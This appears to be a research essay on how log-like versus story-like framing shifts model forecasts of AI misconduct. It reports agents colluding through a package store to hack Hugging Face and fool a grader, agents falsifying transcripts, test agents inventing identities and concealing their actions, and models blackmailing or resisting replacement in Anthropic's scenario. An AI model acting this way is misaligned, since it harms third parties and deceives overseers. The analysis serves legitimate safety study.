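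METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which outside researchers wrote after six days at OpenAI, explains that the agents left messages for each other as directory names in a shared store of software packages. Some of the best evidence on OpenAI's side survived by luck, because the store kept these names as part of its normal operation. But OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased all the messages in the old one. The transcripts of the agents' work gave no times for individual actions, most of them lacked small pieces, and in about 7% of them the agents had falsified some entries. METR found only small, obvious falsifications but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

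A log can also contain evidence that nobody acts on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An outcome field such as INFO or ERROR may not flag a new kind of event, because its value depends on rules that someone wrote in advance.

An audit can leave out related events that fall outside its scope. METR's investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and its account ends with the attack winding down. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, but METR mentions this mainly in footnotes because it was outside the agreed dates. The terms of access also allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information. METR says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting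 investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

The way an auditor picks cases can decide the result. The first 285 or so transcripts that METR received came from a search for signs of intrusion, so almost any agent in that set would look guilty. OpenAI later searched for the name of the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This second set was much better for understanding the attack, but it still couldn't show what an ordinary agent did that day.

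An incident report exists only if something went wrong and somebody noticed. A technical report exists if its authors thought the result was worth publishing. This selection can distort a rate even when every published number is correct. Suppose 40 teams each run a system 50 times to look for a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs, and a team publishes only if it sees the behaviour at least three times. About three teams will publish, and the average rate in their papers will be about 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. The other 37 teams also have accurate results, but those results will be missing from the text used to train predictors.

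### From write-ups to rates

A simple equation covers all these cases. Let w₁ be the chance that somebody writes up a case with misconduct in it, and w₀ the chance that somebody writes up an uneventful case. Then

odds of misconduct among write-ups = true odds × (w₁ / w₀)

Selective reporting can make misconduct look more common than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber-security test in late July. In ten of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, 19 in total. If a run with misconduct were 100 times as likely as an uneventful one to get its own write-up, 90% of the write-ups would feature misconduct. If nobody wrote up the uneventful runs, every write-up would.

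To recover the true odds, a reader would have to divide the observed odds by w₁/w₀, but nobody knows that ratio for the documents in a training set. When w₀ is zero, every write-up contains misconduct, whether the true rate is 8% or one in a million.

AISI published the number of runs, which many incident write-ups leave out, but it describes the four most serious behaviours in some detail and gives the 112 uneventful runs roughly one sentence. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. A model trained on this document gets far more text about ten runs than about the other 112.

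The 8% figure also comes from unusual conditions. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse that are normally on in the public versions. OpenAI, which made one of the models, adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It also has mixed evidence on whether the agent thought the people it was deceiving were real.

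The rate varies a great deal by model. AISI gives the totals for two of the seven models it tested, and subtraction gives the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

So 8% isn't a good forecast for any of them. The runs also weren't independent, so the sample contains less information than 122 separate trials would. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

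Selection also affects which tests get reported at all. AISI went through all 122 runs because its security monitoring had flagged suspicious traffic from one of them. If every run had gone as planned, there would be no incident report. This selection can make rare behaviour look much more common than it is. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and any bad run leads to a report, only about 11% of 122-run tests will produce a report. The average rate within the reported tests will be 0.87%, nearly nine times the true rate. Ten bad runs are too many for this effect to explain much of AISI's figure for this particular test. But estimating a rate for cyber tests in general also requires data from the tests that never led to a report. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which may supply some of that data.

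Press coverage tends to leave out the total number of runs. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, Ahmed (2026) objects to journalists describing AI models as rogues or escaping prisoners, and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the problem of control harder. Yet Ahmed's own summary of the AISI case includes the fake profiles and the attacks but omits the 122 runs.

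### Sober reports of striking events

Dry records can make misconduct look too common or too rare. They can also describe, in flat language, events that a reader would take for fiction. In its summary of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI writes that its models "communicated through unauthorized channels" and "exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure". OpenAI's full technical report has numbered sections with headings such as "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident".

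According to METR's more detailed account, on 8 July an agent assigned to exploit a particular flaw in a program concluded that this was impossible. It was probably right, as the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agent then asked for help through the shared package store, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. They soon worked out how to produce the secret string that would prove they had succeeded, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. Another agent, with a much larger budget, took over this research and assigned work to many others. Eventually about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never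 set up a grader that read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

Some of the agents' written reasoning reads like film dialogue. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". In the previous section's source calculation, such a line was strong evidence of fiction. Genuine reports now contain lines like this, so they should be weaker evidence of fiction for any model trained on those reports.

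A realistic prediction can therefore be dramatic. If someone prompts a text predictor to forecast what tens of thousands of agents will do when many of them have impossible tasks, days to work, no cyber filters and a shared place to leave messages, it should assign a substantial probability to something like the July attack. A continuation in which every agent reports failure and stops would have been a wrong forecast of those events, however sober it sounded. The attack is much weaker evidence about what a customer-service system will do when a newer version is due to replace it on Friday.

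How common the behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. Around 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. At the peak, over 90% of the agents on the board were taking part. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents (the exact number is redacted). The attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or 1.4% of 50,000. None of these figures is the overall rate of misconduct, because METR's data wouldn't include an agent that cheated without visiting the board.

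Agents that behaved well are hard to find in the data for the same reason. One agent found the board, recognised that another agent was uploading malicious datasets and decided to take no part. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for its name, so that people could honour it. An agent that never went near the board would have left no such decision in the record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks researchers would need to do better, including complete transcripts and the ability to search training data to learn how often similar incidents had occurred.

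A sober report can also be slanted in ways that are hard to detect from its style. METR had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analyst didn't say explicitly that this was deceptive. METR worries that its report may make the agents look better-intentioned, or more impressive, than they were.

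### Fiction that looks like a record

For centuries, novelists have used documents to make strange events believable. Epistolary novels consist of letters, diaries and other papers. In Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (1897), a ship captain's log records his crew disappearing one by one. The log appears in a newspaper article that a character has pasted into her journal, so a single passage imitates three kinds of record.

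The SCP Foundation is a more serious problem for anyone writing a documentary frame. It is a collaborative fiction site, launched in 2008, whose contributors write as the staff of a secret organisation that captures and studies paranormal objects. Garbage Day's *The tech bros are making themselves sick* describes the typical format as a report with references to numbered documents and addenda from invented researchers. The subjects include an object that erases people's memory of it and a tomato that throws itself at anyone who tells a bad joke. These reports share the selection problem of incident reports, because ordinary objects are left out.

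In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, posted screenshots on X of ChatGPT producing what seems to be this fiction. *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health* (Wilkins) quotes one of Lewis's prompts, which begins "Return the logged containment entry involving a non-institutional semantic actor". ChatGPT replied with an entry number, a blacked-out access level, a "sealed classification" and a code name for the actor. Another screenshot showed suggested containment measures. Lewis apparently took the answers as confirmation of a real hidden system, and his peers became concerned for him.

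The posts are well documented, but the explanation is less certain. Wilkins describes one theory, that ChatGPT had absorbed large amounts of SCP fiction in training and was repeating its style. Garbage Day says more confidently that Lewis had accidentally set off an SCP role-play, and adds that ChatGPT can carry information over from earlier conversations. Those conversations may have pushed the answers in the same direction, and the screenshots don't show how much each influence contributed.

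The prompt asked for a logged entry, and the model produced one. "Logged" and "entry" suggest a working record, but "containment" and "sealed classification" suggest fiction, and together the words fit an SCP report better than anything a real operations team would write. A prompt about AI safety could easily suggest the same kind of fiction by accident, because "containment" and "anomalous behaviour" are also terms an engineer might use. Redactions don't help distinguish the fiction from real incident reports, which also have them.

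A genuine technical report may also contain machine-written text. Readers suspected this of a technical paper that includes a short account of an AI "going rogue". Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through the company's detector. The detector classified most of the paper as human-written but the rogue-AI passage as AI-written.

One sceptic dismissed Pangram's result because AI-text detectors are notoriously unreliable. Language models learn to imitate human styles, so no detector can perfectly separate human text from machine text, and the sceptic had got Pangram to flag a paragraph written by a person. A defender replied that this paragraph opened with the phrase "As an AI language model", which would mislead almost any detector, and that Pangram produces fewer false positives than its competitors. The defender had also thought the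 disputed passage seemed machine-written before hearing about the test, which gives the result some independent support. However, the defender's confidence in Pangram came partly from its use on LessWrong, where no one can check for certain which posts people wrote themselves.

The contrast within the paper is probably the best argument for the suspicion, since a detector that tended to mistake technical prose for model output should have flagged more of it. But an anecdote differs in style from the technical sections around it, and that could have affected the score. Even if a model wrote the passage, the event may have happened, because researchers also use models to write up real results. However, a model asked to describe a safety incident might add the dramatic details that such stories usually have. Later models would then learn those details from a technical paper, though a documentary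 frame is supposed to guard against them.

### Matching the record to the question

The best record depends on what the user wants to predict:

| Question | Suitable record | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does the system restart or pass a case to a human? | Operational log | Software that records this event every time |
| How often does a system interfere with its replacement? | Audit of a random sample, or a dataset of all cases | A selection rule that ignores the outcome, and someone who checked for interference |
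| What does a system do under specified test conditions? | Technical report | Results for every run, and a commitment to publish whatever the result |
| What happens after an agent has broken the rules? | Incident report | Cases similar to the ones that people detect |

Incident reports are written only when something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often agents break rules. This selection does little harm if the question already assumes that an agent has broken one. For predicting whether operators will shut the system down within an hour, or whether the agent will try again from another account, an incident report is probably more useful than an audit full of uneventful cases.

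Incident reports leave out cases where concealment worked. In AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its malicious code. AISI knows this because it caught the agent anyway. A predictor that has learned about concealment from such reports will tend to predict that it fails, and an audit will correct this only if the auditors can detect what the agent concealed.

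## Does a documentary frame change what models say and do?

Choosing a suitable record helps only if models respond to the form of a prompt. A researcher could test this by writing the same facts as a log and as a story, sampling many continuations of each and comparing them. Most existing experiments change some of the facts or the speaker along with the form, so it's hard to say what caused the difference.

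The experiments also differ in the model's task. In some, the model predicts what another AI will do, as a text predictor would. In others, the model is the AI in the scenario, with an inbox and the ability to send emails. A frame could change one kind of result without changing the other. A model might correctly predict that customer-service systems don't resist being replaced, yet resist its own replacement when it reads about it in that inbox. An acting model chooses among options and sees the results of its choices, so its answers about a hypothetical case are weak evidence of what it would do.

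### Predicting what another AI will do

Mark Keavney proposed an experiment on the forum LessWrong, in *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*. A model reads a hypothetical case, set in the present day, in which a language model learns that a newer one with different values will replace it. The researcher varies whether the case is worded dramatically or mundanely, and whether the instruction is to write a science-fiction story or to predict realistically what will happen. For each of the four combinations, the researcher counts how often the AI in the model's answer misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging the replacement or copying itself elsewhere.

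For documentary frames, the important comparison is between dramatic and mundane wording when the instruction asks for a prediction. If dramatic wording produces more misconduct even when the model has been plainly asked to be realistic, the style of the prompt is affecting the forecast. Finding more misconduct in the stories than in the predictions would show only that the model can apply the rogue-AI plot.

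This comparison can require many samples. Suppose the AI misbehaves in 30% of the predictions with dramatic wording and 10% of those with mundane wording. About 60 predictions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 3% and 1%, it would take more than 750 of each. Realistic rates for routine events are probably closer to the second case, so a small experiment could easily miss an effect that triples the predicted rate.

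Keavney hypothesizes that a pattern models learned from fiction becomes active in a real scenario, not that misbehaving models think they are in a story. A documentary frame wouldn't solve this problem, which is different from mistaken source inference. A model that has learned from novels that AIs resist replacement, and applies this to real ones, will predict resistance in a log too, in the style of a log. In Keavney's design, mistaken genre would produce different rates of misconduct under the two wordings, while a learned pattern would produce a high rate under both.

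A gap wouldn't prove that the dramatic version gives the worse forecast, though. People tend to write dramatically about dramatic events, so even a careful forecaster should give tone some weight.

Keavney has conceded that a bare factual frame may not match real use, where people have names and personal details and use colourful language. That seems right, and it applies to documentary frames in general. A real support desk's tickets contain jokes and angry customers, so a perfectly dry record may look artificial. He also regrets that his outcome measure is a hypothetical prediction rather than real misalignment. This is a serious limitation for learning how ChatGPT or Claude would behave, but it matters much less for forecasts about a third party, because there the prediction is what the user wants.

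*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), a study of where models' statements about themselves come from, includes some data on stories and reports about a third party. Šekrst mainly tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. She asked it ten questions, such as whether it was conscious, in pain or afraid of being shut down, and put each question in five ways. One was the opening of a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question and it answers. Another was the opening of a third-person report of what "the model" did when someone asked. The model continued each opening 25 times per question, which gave 250 continuations per opening.

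| Opening | Version of OLMo | Affirmed | Denied | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | Base model | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Report | Base model | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| Story | Released chat model | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| Report | Released chat model | 1% | 30% | 68% |

The base model's chatbot affirms having an inner life about half as often after the report opening as after the story opening, but it also gives far fewer clear answers of either kind. Among the clear answers, the affirmative share is nearly the same, at 31% after the story opening and 28% after the report opening. Even after the story opening, the chatbot denies having an inner life more than twice as often as it affirms it.

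The gap is much larger in the released chat model, where 39% of clear answers are affirmative after the story opening and only 4% after the report opening. Part of this gap could come from how Šekrst sorted the answers. Her software searched for words and phrases, and most of those that counted as affirmative were in the first person, such as "I feel" or "I am conscious". In a report, "claimed to have feelings" would not count as affirmative, but "no feelings" would count as a denial. Šekrst also points out that the story opening calls for a performance, while the report opening calls for an account of what happened. Genre may have a real effect here, but its size is very uncertain.

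### The blackmail test and its plot

In the blackmail test, the model acts instead of forecasting. The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), and its people and organisations are fictional. According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, the researchers gave each model the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness. They then let it learn from company emails that the company was moving to a "global perspective", that updated versions would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The scenario discouraged milder responses by making the company's decision makers unavailable and letting the model learn that writing to them wouldn't change their minds. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then judged whether each response was attempted blackmail.

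The test is already partly documentary in form, since emails are working documents. But a comment under Keavney's proposal mentions a critique by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found the scenario too story-like and fake. It does read like a story, because a convenient secret appears next to the threat of shutdown, while real inboxes contain a great deal that is unrelated to any plot. That plot would remain if the same facts were put into a log or an audit record.

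The critic later explained that a safety test should come with an argument that a real situation could give the model similar inputs, that the model would respond as it did in the test, and that the response would do harm. This mattered more to the critic than whether the test was realistic. The blackmail scenario is so intricate that the critic couldn't say what its real counterpart would be, or whether the apparent misconduct would be wrong there. In practice, such inputs might come from an attacker who invents a crisis to manipulate the model, but that didn't seem to be Anthropic's main concern.

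The same argument gives prompt writers a way to check a documentary frame. They should be able to say which workplace would have produced the document, which person or program would have written it, and why it stops where it does.

A member of the Anthropic team accepted that the scenario is unrealistic and said the researchers had repeatedly warned against reading it as a forecast of real behavior. Its purpose was to show that there are situations in which a model blackmails someone without being told to misbehave, despite training meant to prevent that. The team member agreed that the model was probably often continuing what it took for fiction, but didn't think this excused the behavior, because nobody can be sure that a model never mistakes ordinary use for fiction too. The researchers had deliberately exploited this tendency because most current models behave well on most normal prompts.

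This is a good defence of the scenario as a stress test. It doesn't support using the blackmail rate to estimate how often a real system would blackmail someone, and the team member didn't claim that it did. The two sides largely agree on the point that matters most for documentary frames, which is that a prompt that seems to be leading up to misconduct makes misconduct more likely. They also have much the same view of the next step. The team member compared the research to a search that starts with highly fictional scenarios that produce misconduct and highly realistic ones that don't, then narrows the gap until it finds the most realistic scenario that still produces it.

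### Ordinary rewrites and one instruction

The critic then built three more ordinary versions, in which a company uses Claude Opus 4 for one feature of an AI product and plans to switch the feature to OpenAI's o3. Employees would plausibly discuss a real change of supplier in this way. These versions also present the model as Claude, which should favour the character that its developers trained. The critic removed a rushed timetable, because Claude had often raised reasonable concerns about it, and made the staff more responsible, although the chief technology officer was still having an affair in two of the three versions. The critic also changed the surname of the officer's mistress, because Claude had often guessed from the original name that she was related to the chief executive and become more suspicious as a result.

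The critic sampled each of the three versions ten times and found blackmail in one of the 30 samples, but may have missed one or two veiled attempts. One version had no affair in it, so it offered nothing obvious to use as blackmail. Leaving that version out gives a fairer figure of one in 20. With so few samples, the true rate for the other two versions could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

However, the model accepted the switch without trying to subvert it in only about half of the samples. In the others, it did things like leak the affair to colleagues or make up technical details to argue that the switch was unsafe. Although the prompt described an ordinary business decision, the model almost always treated the change of supplier in its written reasoning as something like its own death, and many samples used the phrase "existential threat". The critic had expected a more realistic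 setting to produce better behaviour and found these results more alarming than Anthropic's.

All three versions had the same system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads first. One clause told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". The critic deleted this clause from one of the versions with an affair and took ten new samples. None contained self-preserving reasoning. The model either did nothing or tried to help the switch succeed, sometimes with an overeager email about a possible security problem or the chief technology officer's state of mind. But when the critic deleted the clause from the original scenario, the model still resorted to blackmail.

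| Scenario | With the clause | Without the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's original | Blackmail | Blackmail still occurs |
| Ordinary rewrites | Blackmail in 1 of 30 samples, some form of resistance in about half | No resistance in 10 samples of one rewrite |

The deletion is the cleanest comparison in this group because it changed nothing else in the prompt. If the model had still resisted half the time, the chance of seeing no resistance in ten samples would have been about one in a thousand. (The figure of one half covers all three rewrites, so it may be a little off for this one.) This is good evidence of a large effect in this scenario, though ten samples without resistance are still compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 26%.

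The comparison between the original and the rewrites is much harder to interpret. The critic changed the supplier, timetable, characters and dialogue in several steps while looking at the results. The rewrites are less like a plotted story, but they also describe a different event. Both versions used emails, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a log would have done better.

Still, the table shows that the plot of the original scenario was enough to produce blackmail without the clause. The clause was apparently enough to produce resistance in the rewrites, which lacked most of that plot. Making a scenario more ordinary, or removing one strong cue from it, may therefore do little on its own.

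It is unclear whether the clause worked as an instruction or as a cue to genre. The model may have followed it as an instruction to consider its ability to pursue its goals, and so looked for threats to that ability and found one. On this account, genre has little to do with the result. A commenter suggested instead that the clause closely resembles AI-safety writing about systems that protect their goals, and so could lead the model to produce the kind of text in which an AI does that. Another commenter replied that the clause isn't literally an instruction to let nothing stand in the model's way, but agreed that it would be unsurprising if it had a similar effect to one.

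Two further experiments could help to separate these explanations, and both would be worth running before concluding much about genre. The first would reword the instruction in ordinary office language, such as "consider how this change affects your current tasks". Some resistance should remain if the request itself causes it, but most should disappear if the cause is the original wording's association with AI-safety writing. The second would put the original clause in a record about another company's system and have a text predictor continue the record. The predictor would have no instruction to follow, so a rise in predicted resistance would suggest that the clause works as evidence about the system or about the kind of document.

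The clause is harder for someone writing a documentary frame to notice than the dramatic log line in the earlier calculation. An editor would spot a line in which a support agent writes about its own end, but a request to analyse one's situation sounds like ordinary management language and would survive an edit that removed only dramatic wording. Any sentence in the record that describes the system's goals, its options or its reasons to care about the outcome therefore deserves a separate test without it.

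In another, intentionally silly test, the critic took a system prompt from Claude's website and replaced every "Claude" with "Clonge". The model readily called itself Clonge and claimed that Anthropic had given it that name. Models often adopt the identity a prompt gives them, even when they have probably learned a different one in training, and this makes accidental cues more dangerous.

### Changing only the format

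Šekrst ran one comparison that changes only the format. Šekrst gave the three post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B the same prompts with and without the chat template, the turn-marking formatting that was missing when Claude received the request for a poem about cats. Each version produced 1,250 continuations in each format. With the template, the models spoke as an AI in 31% to 34% of their continuations. Without it, they did so in 5% to 7%. The base model, which has no template, did so in 2%.

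The template also changed the answers. For the released version, the results were as follows, with 250 continuations behind each figure:

| Response | Base model, no template | Released model, no template | Released model, with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denied, after a plain question | 41% | 36% | 59% |
| Affirmed, after a plain question | 30% | 32% | 8% |
| Denied, after the prompt said it had no inner life | 54% | 49% | 92% |

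Without the template, the released model answered much like the base model, although post-training had changed its weights. The question was worded identically with and without the template, so its content can't explain the difference. But the model is small, and the comparison measures how it describes itself rather than how it forecasts or acts. Šekrst also warns that raw text is unusual input for a chat-trained model, and treats the comparison as a limit on how much the format contributes.

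If larger models behave similarly, pasting a log into a chat window is a weak way to use a documentary frame. The model receives a user's message that contains a log, and the most likely next text is an assistant's reply. The chat template's markers may influence the model more than the log's timestamps. A base model avoids this problem, and so does a chat-trained model if its developer allows raw text without the template. The user then loses some of what post-training added, which could help or hurt the forecast.

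The same study shows how strongly the type of document can determine what a model writes. When Šekrst asked the released model, through the template, to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with activities such as a walk by a river or a jog in the park. When she asked for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had AI content. Most diaries are by people, and the model apparently defaulted to a human author. Similarly, a model writing an operational log for an advanced AI system could fill in the restarts and full disks of ordinary software.

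Requiring a short answer also changed the results. When Šekrst asked plainly whether the released model was conscious, 23 of its 25 answers were no and two were yes. When the prompt asked for one word without hedging, 15 were no and nine were yes. The samples are small, but the result is relevant to outcome fields, because a column that accepts only 0 or 1 also requires a one-word answer, and that requirement may shift the forecast. A user can check by asking for a forecast of the same event in a full sentence and seeing whether the two roughly agree.

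### When documentation makes a model read more into a case

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) includes a condition called documentation framing, which sounds like a direct test of the idea. The study gave seven small chat-trained models 653 mildly worded personal concerns, each written in six versions, and labelled each reply by how much it read into the person's state. Restrained replies offered support and stayed close to what the person had said, while interpretive replies inferred hidden feelings or came close to a diagnosis.

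Documentation framing produced the most interpretation, multiplying the odds of an interpretive reply by about six compared with the basic version. The direction of this effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain because the reported rates conflict. For Gemma-9B, the main text gives a rate of 63% under documentation framing, while the appendix gives 96%. The main text also describes documentation framing as having lower rates at one point, which contradicts the rest of the results.

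The study doesn't measure whether an AI misbehaves, so it isn't evidence that records make AI forecasts more dramatic. It also doesn't isolate the effect of format. In the example Bedoui and colleagues give, the basic version is a person saying that they have felt emotionally unsettled lately and don't know what to make of it. The documentation version begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty with subtle emotional distress". It changes the speaker from the person to a clinician, makes the person a patient, and adds "distress". A sensible human reader would also infer more from the second version, because clinicians write notes about people who may have something wrong with them.

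Two other versions added a short phrase before the person's sentence, which stayed intact at least in the published examples. Adding "In a mental health support setting" made no detectable difference overall, while "As someone seeking psychologically informed guidance" nearly tripled the odds of an interpretive reply. The first phrase gives only a setting, but the second is close to a request for an interpretation. This fits with the blackmail rewrites, where one clause about what the model should consider had a large effect. It's also a reason to doubt that a heading like "Incident log" will do much by itself if the entries below it still suggest a particular reading.

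In AI forecasts too, a record carries its profession's habits of interpretation. A clinical note encourages a clinical interpretation, and a security log may well encourage a search for intruders. The telecoms company's Friday changeover would probably look more suspicious in a security team's record than in the support desk's, even if both listed the same events.

### Business records that turned into melodrama

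Vending-Bench, a test published by Andon Labs in 2025, shows that routine material doesn't guarantee a routine continuation. An AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. It orders stock by email, sets prices, checks its balance and pays a small daily fee, so most of what it reads and writes is the ordinary paperwork of a small shop. The best models made a profit in most runs, but some runs of every model went badly wrong.

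A prompt full of stock levels and invoices can still lead to melodrama. In one Andon Labs run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if stock had arrived when it hadn't, got into difficulties, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing two-dollar daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extravagant legal threats over a delivery it treated as missing. These models are now old, and each had only five runs. Andon Labs also didn't compare formats, so the results can't show whether the same business would have gone better or worse as a story.

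A likely reason is that the agent's own output becomes part of what it reads next. A mistaken complaint to a supplier is a small departure from ordinary business correspondence, but once it's in the record, the record looks a bit more like a dispute, and an angrier email becomes a reasonable prediction. If each new log entry had a 1% chance of introducing such a departure, 100 entries would contain at least one about 63% of the time. The original frame would also make up a shrinking share of the text as the log grew.

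The same thing can happen to a text predictor that writes a long log one line at a time. Reading a single outcome field largely avoids this, because the model adds only one token and never continues from its own mistakes. For a question that needs a long continuation, such as what a system does over a month, a user could sample one day at a time, starting each day from a fresh copy of the record and carrying forward only the facts the next day depends on. This would also remove some real escalation, because real disputes grow in much the same way.

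## Are the drier predictions more accurate?

A documentary frame that lowers the predicted rate of misconduct may also make the forecast less accurate. In the earlier made-up calculation, a log format cut predicted rebellion from 45% to about 10%, and an accurate source label cut it to about 1%. Nobody can say which of these forecasts is most accurate without knowing how often such systems rebel, which requires real outcomes and a way to score forecasts against them.

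### Calibration and log loss

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 8% of events given an 8% chance occur. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Suppose half of all systems interfere with their replacement in 15% of cases and the other half in 1%. A forecaster who always says 8% is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which systems to watch. One who says 15% for the first group and 1% for the second is also calibrated, and much more useful.

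Log loss tells the two apart. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 8% costs 2.53 if the event occurs and 0.08 if it doesn't. With a true rate q and a forecast p,

expected log loss = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster can't gain by overstating or understating the probability. In the example, the forecaster who always says 8% has an average loss of 0.28, and the better-informed one has 0.24. Developers train base models to reduce the same quantity, but over the tokens of documents. A model can therefore be well calibrated about what documents say but badly calibrated about the systems they describe.

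Many forecasting studies use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Suppose the true rate of some misconduct is 8%, about the share of runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test:

| Prediction | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.61 | 0.2105 |
| 8% | 0.28 | 0.0736 |
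| 1% | 0.38 | 0.0785 |
| 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.0798 |
| 0.01% | 0.74 | 0.0800 |

A forecast of 1% is eight times too low but still much better than the dramatic frame's 45%. A frame that lowers the forecast to 0.01%, however, does worse than the dramatic one. A low forecast does as badly as the 45% forecast at about 0.05%, or one in 2,100. The Brier score barely penalizes this error and rates 0.01% almost as highly as the correct answer. A study that reports only Brier scores could easily miss a frame that makes rare events look impossible.

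The ranking also depends on the true rate. If misconduct happens in one case in 1,000, a forecast of 0.01% has a lower expected log loss than a forecast of 1%.

### Stories that forecast the Oscars

An early result favours stories. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, asked ChatGPT about the events of 2022 in the spring of 2023, when its training data ended in September 2021. Their direct prompt listed the nominees for an Oscar and asked which was most likely to win. Their story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 100 times between them. With GPT-4, the share of answers that named the real winner rose in all five categories:

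| Award | Winner | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The story prompt mostly failed on Best Picture, and with the older GPT-3.5 it could produce the same wrong winner most of the time. J. K. Simmons won the supporting-actor award in 83% of GPT-3.5's scenes and Olivia Colman won Best Actress in 69%, but both lost in reality. The table also provides less evidence than it appears to, because each award has only one outcome, no matter how many times someone repeats the prompt.

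A correct answer isn't necessarily calibrated. In September 2021 nobody had voted, and the awards that usually foreshadow the Oscars were months away, so a realistic forecast for Kotsur would have been well below 100%. Such certainty raises the suspicion that some news from 2022 had got into the training data. Pham and Cunningham checked by asking the models about basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office hits from after the cutoff, and the models failed every time. This makes general access to later news unlikely, but a stray article about the Oscars could still have got in.

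They also asked for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request. In a scene with an unnamed economist lecturing to students, the figures were mostly wrong. In a scene where Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech, GPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline. Its inflation figures came closer to what consumers had expected than to what happened. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine in the prompt made the forecasts worse, although the information was true and relevant.

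Pham and Cunningham suspect that the story bypassed a reluctance to forecast that OpenAI had built into the model. In their medical example, GPT-4 declined to diagnose a headache with blood in the urine, but when they asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, the doctor in it mentioned an infection, kidney stones and cancer.

The Best Actor figures support this explanation. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 made no prediction in 48% of trials and named several people in 26%. In the other 26 trials it named one person, and it correctly chose Will Smith in 19 of them, or 73%. Most of the jump from 19% to 97% therefore came from getting GPT-4 to name one person. For Best Actress, only about 22% of single answers were correct, so the story's 42% was still an improvement.

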